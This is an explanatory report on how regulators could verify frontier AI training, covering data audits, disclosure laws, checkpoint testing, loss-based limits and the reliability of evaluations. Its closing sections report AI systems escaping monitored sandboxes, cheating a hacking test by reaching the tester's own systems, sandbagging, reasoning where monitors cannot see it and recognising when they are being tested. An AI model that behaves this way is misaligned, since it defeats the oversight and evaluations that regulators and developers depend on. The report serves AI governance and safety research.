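Searching all the training data would take relatively little compute. A classifier with 100 million parameters would need about 8 × 10^21 operations to read all 40 trillion tokens, roughly 1/12,000 of the compute for the training run. But at the same error rate it would flag 40 million harmless documents. Expert time is the limiting resource, so a larger and more accurate model would have to screen the flagged documents before any expert examined them.

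Inspectors who already know which documents they are looking for can search an index of the training data. Shi and colleagues indexed the full training data of each OLMo 2 model and looked up every 13-token sequence in each of their outside texts to confirm that the texts were not in the training data. Inspectors could do the same with a confidential list of hazardous papers. They could also run known hazardous documents through the developer's filter and count how many it misses, to judge how far to trust the filter on the rest of the data.

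A search of this kind at frontier scale is still a proposal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists several unsolved problems in the field, including identifying problematic data, building tools to analyse very large data sets and verifying training data.

### Data that developers generate themselves

Web pages and books exist outside the developer's files, so an inspector can compare the developer's copy with the original. Text that a model wrote for training has no outside original, so the developer's record of how it was made is the only evidence of where it came from.

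For synthetic text, that record would have to identify the checkpoint that generated it, the prompts and settings, and the rules for choosing which outputs to keep. Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the generations. Rounding differences can change the text when a generation is rerun, so inspectors would need either software that reproduces results exactly or a test of whether each recorded text is a likely output of the declared checkpoint.

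A model trained on prohibited documents can reword what it learned in the training text it generates, and a search of that text for the original documents would find nothing. A licence that prohibits certain material would therefore have to cover the data used to train each model in the chain. If the text came from another company's model, an inspector could compare the number of tokens the developer declared with the number in that company's customer logs.

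Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle data that arrives in large batches, as long as the developer fixes the contents and order of each batch before training on it. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the data depends on what the model does next. Liu and Sharma's system could in principle record any kind of weight update, but they tested it on pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, the model practises in an environment, a program that sets tasks and scores the attempts. An environment that simulates a company network and rewards the model for breaking in could teach it to attack computers, even if the environment contained no hazardous documents. Inspectors would have to read the tasks and the scoring code, and run the environment to see what earns a reward. They could also rescore a sample of recorded attempts and compare the new scores with those in the training record.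 If the scores did not match, the developer might have trained the model with a different version of the environment.

### Permission to use the data

A training record can show that a developer used a book but not whether it bought, licensed or pirated the copy. To check, an inspector would pick documents at random and ask the developer to trace each one to a contract, a receipt or the log of the crawler that collected it. The inspector could then compare these with the records of rights holders and website owners.

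Inspectors may be able to trace many documents only as far as a data set somebody else compiled. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, that found licence information ambiguous or missing across widely used collections. In those cases an inspector could establish that the developer had no evidence of permission, but that wouldn't prove it lacked permission. The training licence would need to specify who bears that uncertainty.

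### What developers disclose now

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum contents.

| Type of data | Required detail |
|---|---|
| All text | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
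| Public data sets | Names of those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type, and a general description of the rest |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Synthetic data | Names of the generating models if they are on the market, and information about any others |

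The upper limit of the template's middle size band is 10,000 times the lower limit. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a data set of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed. The template has no separate field for reinforcement-learning environments and does not require the developer to state the proportions in which it mixed its sources. The Commission's AI Office can fine a developer for an inadequate summary, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

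Developers have to publish the summary only when they put a model on the EU market, so a model kept for internal use does not need one. For models put on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to publish it.

Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026 after an exhaustive search. By early December, AIAL's grading site, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need one but for which none could be found. The site gave the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small developer, got an A+, so the template allows for useful summaries.

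The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright, among other subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the data behind generative AI systems offered to the public. Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly, without details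 of individual data sets. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that an illustrator might learn from a summary where a data set came from and when the developer collected it, but not whether it contains a particular drawing. xAI, the developer of Grok, is trying to block the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November.

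### Keeping the data confidential

Developers regard their choice and mixture of data as a trade secret, and a detailed list would help competitors copy it and help rights holders sue. The Commission accepted part of this argument. It asks for little detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know about their own contracts, and it leaves the exact mixture out of the summary.

These reasons for limiting public disclosure are weaker when the developer reports confidentially to a regulator. A licence could require a full inventory of data sets, with their sizes and sources, while the public version stayed short. Developers would still worry about leaks and about inspectors who later work for a competitor.

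Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the developer to hand over its data, weights and code, but they suggest that the developer give the regulator only hashes and bring the files themselves to a trusted cluster, like the one Shavit proposed for re-running training segments. Inspectors could search for hazardous material on the same cluster, which would also let them keep their list of hazardous documents secret from the developer.

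Cryptography could further reduce what inspectors see. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request a calculation on the hidden data, such as a count of the documents that contain a given passage, and get the result with a proof that it is correct. *ZKPROV* (2025) would let a developer prove, without publishing the data, that a model was trained on a data set an authority had approved.

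Proving a frontier model's entire training run still takes too much computation. A regulator could instead re-run segments to link the committed data to the weights, and use proofs only for questions about the data. The developer would then have to reveal the sampled segments on the trusted cluster, but could keep the rest of its data private.

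## What intermediate checkpoints show

Records of compute and data describe what went into a model. An inspector can find out what training has produced so far by testing a checkpoint mid-run, while there is still time to strengthen the safeguards or stop the run.

Every checkpoint contains the model's weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model requires only those weights, the model's design and its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). To resume training, the developer also needs a more precise copy of the weights, which takes 4 bytes per weight, and the optimiser's running averages, which take another 8. The total is 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for this model. The earlier figure of 12 bytes for re-running segments leaves out the 2-byte copy,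 which a computer can recreate from the precise one. The checkpoint also includes the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator, which take up almost no space.

An inspector who only wants to test the model needs just the 2-terabyte version, which contains the weights. A thief could also use and fine-tune the model without the other 12 terabytes. Copying the weights would take about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

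### Four ways to give access

| Access | What an inspector can learn | Added risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | How the model answers, and its loss if the interface also returns the probability of each token | Low, although a stolen login would let someone use the model or train an imitation on its answers |
| Work on the developer's premises | Also how the model's internals behave, and what it does with safeguards off | No new copy, but more people close to the weights |
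| Fine-tuning rights | What the model can do after further training, including things it had learned to refuse | No new copy leaves the site, but each fine-tuned version needs protection and may be more dangerous than the original |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above, in tests the developer cannot watch | Highest, because a second site holds the model |

When an inspector queries a checkpoint through an interface, the developer controls the machine that answers. The developer can see the questions, and the inspector has to trust that the answers come from the checkpoint under test. Working on the developer's premises reduces that problem, since the inspector can watch the machine load a file and check the file's hash. Only a copy of the checkpoint gives the inspector full independence, and whether that justifies the added risk should depend on how much assurance the regulator needs.

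The right to fine-tune a model is valuable to inspectors because refusals can hide a skill. A model that declines to write malicious code may still be able to, and a short round of further training would often reveal that ability. The developer can offer fine-tuning as a service, where the inspector submits training examples and queries the resulting model without needing a copy of the weights.

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador proposes rating data centres by the strength of the attacks they can withstand, from moderate efforts up to those of state agencies. The required level would rise with the capabilities the developer forecasts. It would apply to every place the developer stores the model, to employees' logins, and to the code used to reach the model. A regulator that took a copy of the model would need a laboratory rated at the same level, or that laboratory would become the weakest point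 in the system. Regulators would do better to run most tests on the developer's site, with a hash check and fine-tuning rights, and to reserve the trusted cluster that Shavit proposed for the few tests that must stay secret.

### Forecasts, tolerance ranges and pauses

The checkpoint forecasts in Salvador's licence application could be scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), each with a tolerance range to allow for chance and uncertainty. The developer must support the forecasts with evidence, such as results from smaller models, and the regulator is unlikely to grant the licence if it cannot confirm the reasoning is sound.

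During training, the developer tests the checkpoints itself. Salvador suggests running small tests very often, larger ones less often and the full set at regular intervals. The table shows how this might work for one benchmark, with invented scores out of 100.

| Share of training complete | Original forecast | Result | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30–38 | 36 | |
| 50% | 42–50 | 57 | |
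| 75% | 50–60 | 70 | 66–74 |
| 100% | 56–68 | | 72–82 |

The result at the halfway point is outside the range the developer forecast, so the developer has to revise its later forecasts. The developer may not be able to explain the surprise, and Salvador does not insist that it do so. The regulator can regain confidence if the new forecasts prove correct, as they do here 75 per cent of the way through the run, or if the developer can show that the new abilities are no cause for concern.

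If the revised forecasts end well above the original ones, the developer has to increase safety and security to match. The board can also order a pause if progress is extreme, such as when a model equals the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. It can do the same if the revised forecast would probably have led it to refuse the licence. In the example, the board would ask whether it would have licensed a model expected to score 72 to 82 at that site.

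A pause does no technical harm, because the developer can resume from the full checkpoint, but it is expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour, 50,000 idle chips cost $2.4 million a day. That cost discourages low forecasts, but a developer could also avoid it by asking for a wide range, such as 30 to 80, that would never trigger a pause. Salvador would accept wide ranges only for unusually novel models and have the developer narrow them as training proceeds. A regulator could also base the required safeguards on the top of the range, so that a wide range would require more expensive safeguards.

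Nobody has tried this procedure on a frontier run. It resembles the interim analyses of drug trials, but a trial's outcome measure is fixed in advance, whereas an AI developer has to forecast scores on tests that may not measure what matters.

### Predicting the loss

Forecasts usually start with the loss, because it follows a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws*, an online tutorial, describes how developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size they plan to build. A simple form of the curve is:

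L(C) = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss after training with compute C, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants k and a determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose a developer trains three small models and gets the first three losses below.

| Training compute | Loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.100 | Measured |
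| 10^23 | 1.000 | Measured |
| 10^24 | 0.920 | Measured |
| 10^25 | 0.856 | Forecast |
| 10^26 | 0.805 | Forecast |

The loss fell by 0.100 with the first tenfold increase in compute and by 0.080 with the second, so the second fall was 80 per cent of the first. If that ratio holds, the next two tenfold increases should lower the loss by 0.064 and 0.051, to 0.805 at the licensing threshold. E, the loss that the curve approaches as compute grows, is 0.6. The three small models took about 1 per cent of the compute of the large one, so an inspector could ask for their checkpoints, measure the losses again and repeat the calculation.

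The forecast is sensitive to small errors, so a tolerance range has to allow for them. If the third loss had been 0.922 instead of 0.920, the forecast for 10^26 would have been 0.814.

This curve describes models that have finished training, so an inspector also cannot read the expected loss at the halfway checkpoint straight off it. Developers usually make large adjustments to the weights for most of a run and much smaller ones towards the end, when the loss drops noticeably. A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore has a higher loss than a finished model that used the same compute. To compare them fairly, the developer can train a copy of the checkpoint briefly with shrinking adjustments and test the result.

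### Why the loss does not predict particular skills

Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting one step right | Loss on that step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

The loss keeps falling, by smaller and smaller amounts, while the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. An inspector who knew the loss on just these steps could have forecast the change. But the published loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. If one token in 100,000 depends on the skill, a one-point drop in the loss on those tokens would lower the average by only 0.00001.

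Multiple-choice benchmark scores also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which a curve fitted to the loss on correct text doesn't measure.

Salvador suggests converting forecasts of loss into forecasts of skills, but concedes that the method may miss abilities that appear suddenly. A checkpoint can therefore fall within every forecast range and still have a hazardous skill that nobody predicted. Inspectors would have to test for such skills directly at each major checkpoint, regardless of its loss.

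### The proposal to limit loss

In late 2026 the loss itself became a candidate for regulation. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements and argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity and loss contain the same information, and the figures below are losses.

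OpenAI measured its models' loss on internal code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. As the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

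Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. That uncertainty is a reason to have a limit, but also a reason not to use the loss to predict specific dangers.

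On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a broader version of the proposal. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. The Rupture Brief notes that they named no outside verifier or government overseer.

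### How fast the loss is falling

Two days after Pachocki's essay, the nonprofit evaluator METR analysed the 13 published measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which is barely longer than a single training run.

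The cause of the acceleration is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The turning point coincides with a model that Brockman had described in similar terms. If gw is right, part of the acceleration was a one-off recovery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that account. He also reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. He doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

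Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. METR's hypothesis, given in a note of 5 December, is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which a measure of single-token prediction would not include (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Whatever the explanation, a forecast of OpenAI's 2026 models based on the company's earlier releases would have been far outside any reasonable tolerance range.

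### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper that introduced scaling laws for language models. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training or the test format, and a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

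The evidence for the first drawback is strong. Anthropic compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on its own capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit based only on loss would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3.

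The third predicted drawback is that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, and then be ready to make a large jump as soon as the limit rose. Lorica (2026) attributes this warning to Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Caputo (2025) raised a similar problem with regulation in general in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that governments were writing rules on the assumption that more pretraining was the route to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods.

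Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research. For a licensing authority, the loss is more useful as a check on pretraining than as the limit itself. It is easy to measure, it changes smoothly, and an unexpected fall is an early sign that the original forecasts were wrong.

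### What a regulator would need to measure loss itself

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their loss figures are not comparable, although the slopes of their loss curves are. A regulator would need its own test text, which would be the same for every developer and which no model had trained on. It could use newly commissioned writing and unpublished government documents and code. Inspectors could search the declared training data for copies, as Shi and colleagues did for OLMo 2.

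The regulator would also have to correct for differences between tokenizers. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 1,000-character passage, each with a total loss of 225. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, but the loss per character is 0.225 for both. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy. The arithmetic is simple, but the rule would have to require the adjustment.

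Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on more code will predict code better but may not be better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models that combined the public data sets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by benchmark scores instead of loss on a fixed text. At the scale they tested, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matters that much at the frontier too, a regulator should measure loss on several kinds of text and report each result separately.

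The test has to be large enough to detect small changes. If the loss varies by about 0.3 from one document to another, a test on 10,000 documents has a margin of error of about 0.006, equal to more than three months of progress at OpenAI's old rate. A million documents would reduce the margin to 0.0006. Computing time is not an obstacle, since one chip could score 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each in about six hours for the example model with 400 billion active parameters. Finding a million unpublished documents would be much harder.

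Inspectors would then need the probability the model gives to each token and the weights from the end of pretraining, whose hash should match the training record. They would have to run the test on a trusted machine to keep the text secret, because a developer that saw the text could prepare for the next test. Cryptographic proofs of the kind Liang and colleagues tested could confirm the loss without revealing the weights, but the developer would see the text, and so far the proofs have worked only on much smaller models.

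Developers normally want a low loss, but a legal limit would also give them a reason to make the measured loss look high. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity with little harm to the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known data set would be trivial. Testing on secret, varied text would make this harder. An inspector could also compare the loss with the developer's scaling forecast and with benchmark scores, and investigate a model that predicts text badly but solves problems well.

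### Why a raw checkpoint understates the final model

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so if an inspector gives it a question, it may produce a list of similar questions instead of an answer. It has had little or no training in following instructions, using software tools or working through long problems, so a poor score may show only that it did not respond in the way the inspector expected.

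o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index with almost no change in loss, which gives an idea of how much later training can add. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than GPT-4o but scores only 10 points higher. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

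Salvador wants developers to fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint before testing it. The simplest version trains the copy to follow instructions, which takes very little compute. This corrects for test failures that occur because the checkpoint can't yet follow instructions, but not for the effects of the months of reinforcement learning still to come. Repeating that reinforcement learning at every checkpoint would take too much compute.

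A regulator could estimate the remaining gain from the developer's previous model. If that model gained 15 points between a lightly tuned checkpoint and its release, the forecast for the new one should add at least 15. This may be too low, since post-training methods improve from one generation to the next. Salvador's "safety buffer", which requires safeguards to cover capabilities somewhat beyond those expected, would help if the forecast is too low.

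The most informative checkpoints may be those saved during post-training, when the skills that concern a regulator change fastest and the loss no longer tracks them. A regulator that runs most of its tests during pretraining, because most of the compute is used there, would miss these checkpoints. The drawback of later checkpoints is that a more capable model is more likely to recognise a test and behave differently.

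### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A test result is of little use if the developer deploys a different model. The inspector can hash the weights when testing them and later compare that hash with the hash of the file on the servers.

The hashes of the tested weights and the file in use can differ for innocent reasons. Developers often store each weight less precisely for everyday use, in one byte or less instead of two, to make the model cheaper to run. This changes every hash and can slightly change the model's behaviour. The inspector would need to run the conversion program on the tested weights and check that the result matches the file in use. This works only if the conversion gives exactly the same output each time, so the licence should require that. If the conversion noticeably changes the model's behaviour, the inspector should test the converted model as well.

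Confirming that a weights file is on a server does not prove that the server uses it to answer users. The attestations described earlier cover only the firmware and the software at launch. An attestation could also include the hash of whatever weights the server loads, but the software would have to add the weights to the measurement, and inspectors would have to check that software too.

An inspector can also compare the answers of the model in use with those of the tested model. If the tested model gives a certain answer to a question 70 per cent of the time and a substitute gives it 60 per cent of the time, about 350 queries would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. The queries should come from ordinary customer accounts so that the developer cannot recognise them. This test would expose a wholesale substitution but would probably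 miss a change that affected only rare requests. For a model used only inside the company, the inspector would need an employee's account or access to the internal servers.

The same weights can also behave differently in a different setting. A developer can change the instructions that the model receives with every request, give it new tools, or remove a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Salvador's process regulates the model and not the systems built on it, so a matching hash would still satisfy it after any of these changes. A licence that relied on test results would have to record the instructions, tools and filters used in the test along with the hash.

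Frequent updates create a similar problem. If a developer releases new weights every few weeks, each version has a new hash and differs from the model the inspectors tested. Requiring a full retest every time would be slow, and exempting "minor" updates would let many small changes add up to a large one. A workable rule would require the developer to file each version's hash with a record of the training since the last full test, and to run a short set of tests on that version. The developer would repeat the full set once the accumulated training or the change in scores passed an agreed limit.

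## Whether evaluation results can be relied on

A matching hash identifies the model that a developer tested. The regulator must still find out whether the developer ran the test as reported, and whether the score reflects what the model can do. A score can be misleading even when the developer reports it honestly. For example, a model might fail every task in a hacking test because one of its tools was broken.

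Published evaluation results often lack the detail needed to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. For 98.2 per cent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where more than one had, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent about half the time. A regulator whose score differs from the developer's cannot assume dishonesty, because the two may have used different settings.

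### Repeating a sample of the tests

Salvador's regulator would repeat some of the developer's experiments and keep secret which ones it chose. There can be many results to choose from. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. Suppose a developer filed 212 scores with a regulator and ten were false. An inspector who repeated 53 of the tests, chosen at random, would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one score was false, the chance of including it would be 25 per cent.

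The inspector also has to recognise a false score, which is harder when genuine scores vary. Developers usually have a model choose randomly among likely words, so its answers change from run to run. If it gets about 70 per cent of 500 questions right, two genuine runs can differ by up to about 6 points. If the developer keeps every answer, the inspector can check the score more precisely by re-marking a sample of the answers, without running the model.

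Developers have voluntarily promised little outside replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed companies' own safety policies, gave one company's framework 25 per cent for its commitment to such replication. The company had promised only to work with third parties when it judged their testing necessary.

### Keeping both the questions and the model secret

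Inspectors want to keep their questions secret from the developer, which has its own weights to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that work on outside access had focused on the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's.

A secure enclave can protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. It is a sealed area of a computer where even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two rounds of trials. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the method on GPT-2, an old public model, with public questions. In 2026, Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, into enclaves. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on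 AI auditing, then tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own. Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the answers.

Google DeepMind (2026) presented the trial as a way to stop developers from using test questions to improve a model's later scores. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on the chips' attestations to know that Google could not look inside. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and a frontier model would need many more chips working together.

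### Signed results

An enclave can also sign the result of a test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), in which the developer submits encrypted weights and the auditor submits encrypted questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of all three to the score. It publishes the statement in a public log, where a user can later check that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

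The researchers tried this on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | In the enclave | On an ordinary AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The cost was about 48 times as high, mostly because the enclave used ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on AI chips to reduce that to about five times. The lower accuracy came mainly from storing each weight in 4 bits so that the model would fit. The signature therefore covered a slightly weaker model than the original.

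A signature prevents a developer from inventing a score or testing a substitute, but it doesn't show that the test was well designed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that a way to prove that the same model was trained, tested and deployed was one to four years away. It rated developers' unverified reports as providing "very little confidence".

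### Selective reporting

Suppose a licence allows a model to complete at most 15 of 100 hazardous tasks, and the model's true success rate is 20 per cent. The model has about a 13 per cent chance of meeting the limit on a single test. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 75 per cent, and an enclave would still sign that score because it is genuine.

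Filing a test plan in advance makes selective reporting harder. Before testing, the developer sends the regulator a hash of a document that lists the questions, the settings, the number of runs, the grounds for discarding a run and the score that counts as a failure. Afterwards, the inspector compares the plan with the results and searches the scheduler logs for test jobs missing from the report. The developer should still be free to run extra tests if it reports them. Reuel and colleagues include test plans in their reporting framework, but leave them to separate registration systems because such plans rarely appear in published results.

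The plan also needs to specify which runs count towards a percentage. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the rate was about 16 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a developer free to choose between them after the test would have a reason to report the lower one.

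### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test, which depends on the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. A model that completes a task in 5 per cent of attempts will usually fail if it gets one try, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. A criminal who can check whether an attempt worked therefore has reason to try again after a failure.

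Faulty tests can hide a skill completely. AISI once set a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible, so it could not judge the model's skill from its failure. AISI reports that the model went so far in trying to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to reach the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert. Inspectors can guard against faulty tests by first having a skilled person or another model complete each task in the same environment.

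Cheating can also raise a score, so someone has to read the logs of successful runs. AISI built a monitor to find cheating attempts, but treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

Even a sound test may be too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model completed some that no public model METR had previously tested had managed, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to base that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. A year earlier, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) said that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage skills.

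### Contaminated test sets

A test set is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data. Contamination usually raises the score. This makes a model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous skills, which may cost the developer money but does not endanger the public. Contamination matters more when the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. The model can then look safer than it is, because it may have memorised the right refusals and still help with a request it has never seen.

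Inspectors can search the declared training data for the evaluation questions. They can also test the model on new questions of the same difficulty. A model that scores 90 per cent on the original questions and 70 per cent on the new ones has probably memorised some of the answers.

### Sandbagging

A developer would benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous skills because it would then need fewer safeguards. It could instruct or train a model to sandbag (perform below its true ability). A model might also sandbag without instruction, for example if it had learned in training that high scores on certain tests lead to restrictions.

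*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that as of December 2025 AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. That finding is now a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believed.

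A short round of fine-tuning on correct solutions can expose sandbagging, as well as skills hidden by refusals. But it can also teach a new skill, so inspectors should give the same training to a model known to lack that skill and compare the gains. They can also look for inconsistent scores, such as excellent results in programming but very poor ones in hacking.

Inspectors can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI found that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning could also underperform deliberately without its written reasoning showing it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings,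 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than they expected.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave well only during the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

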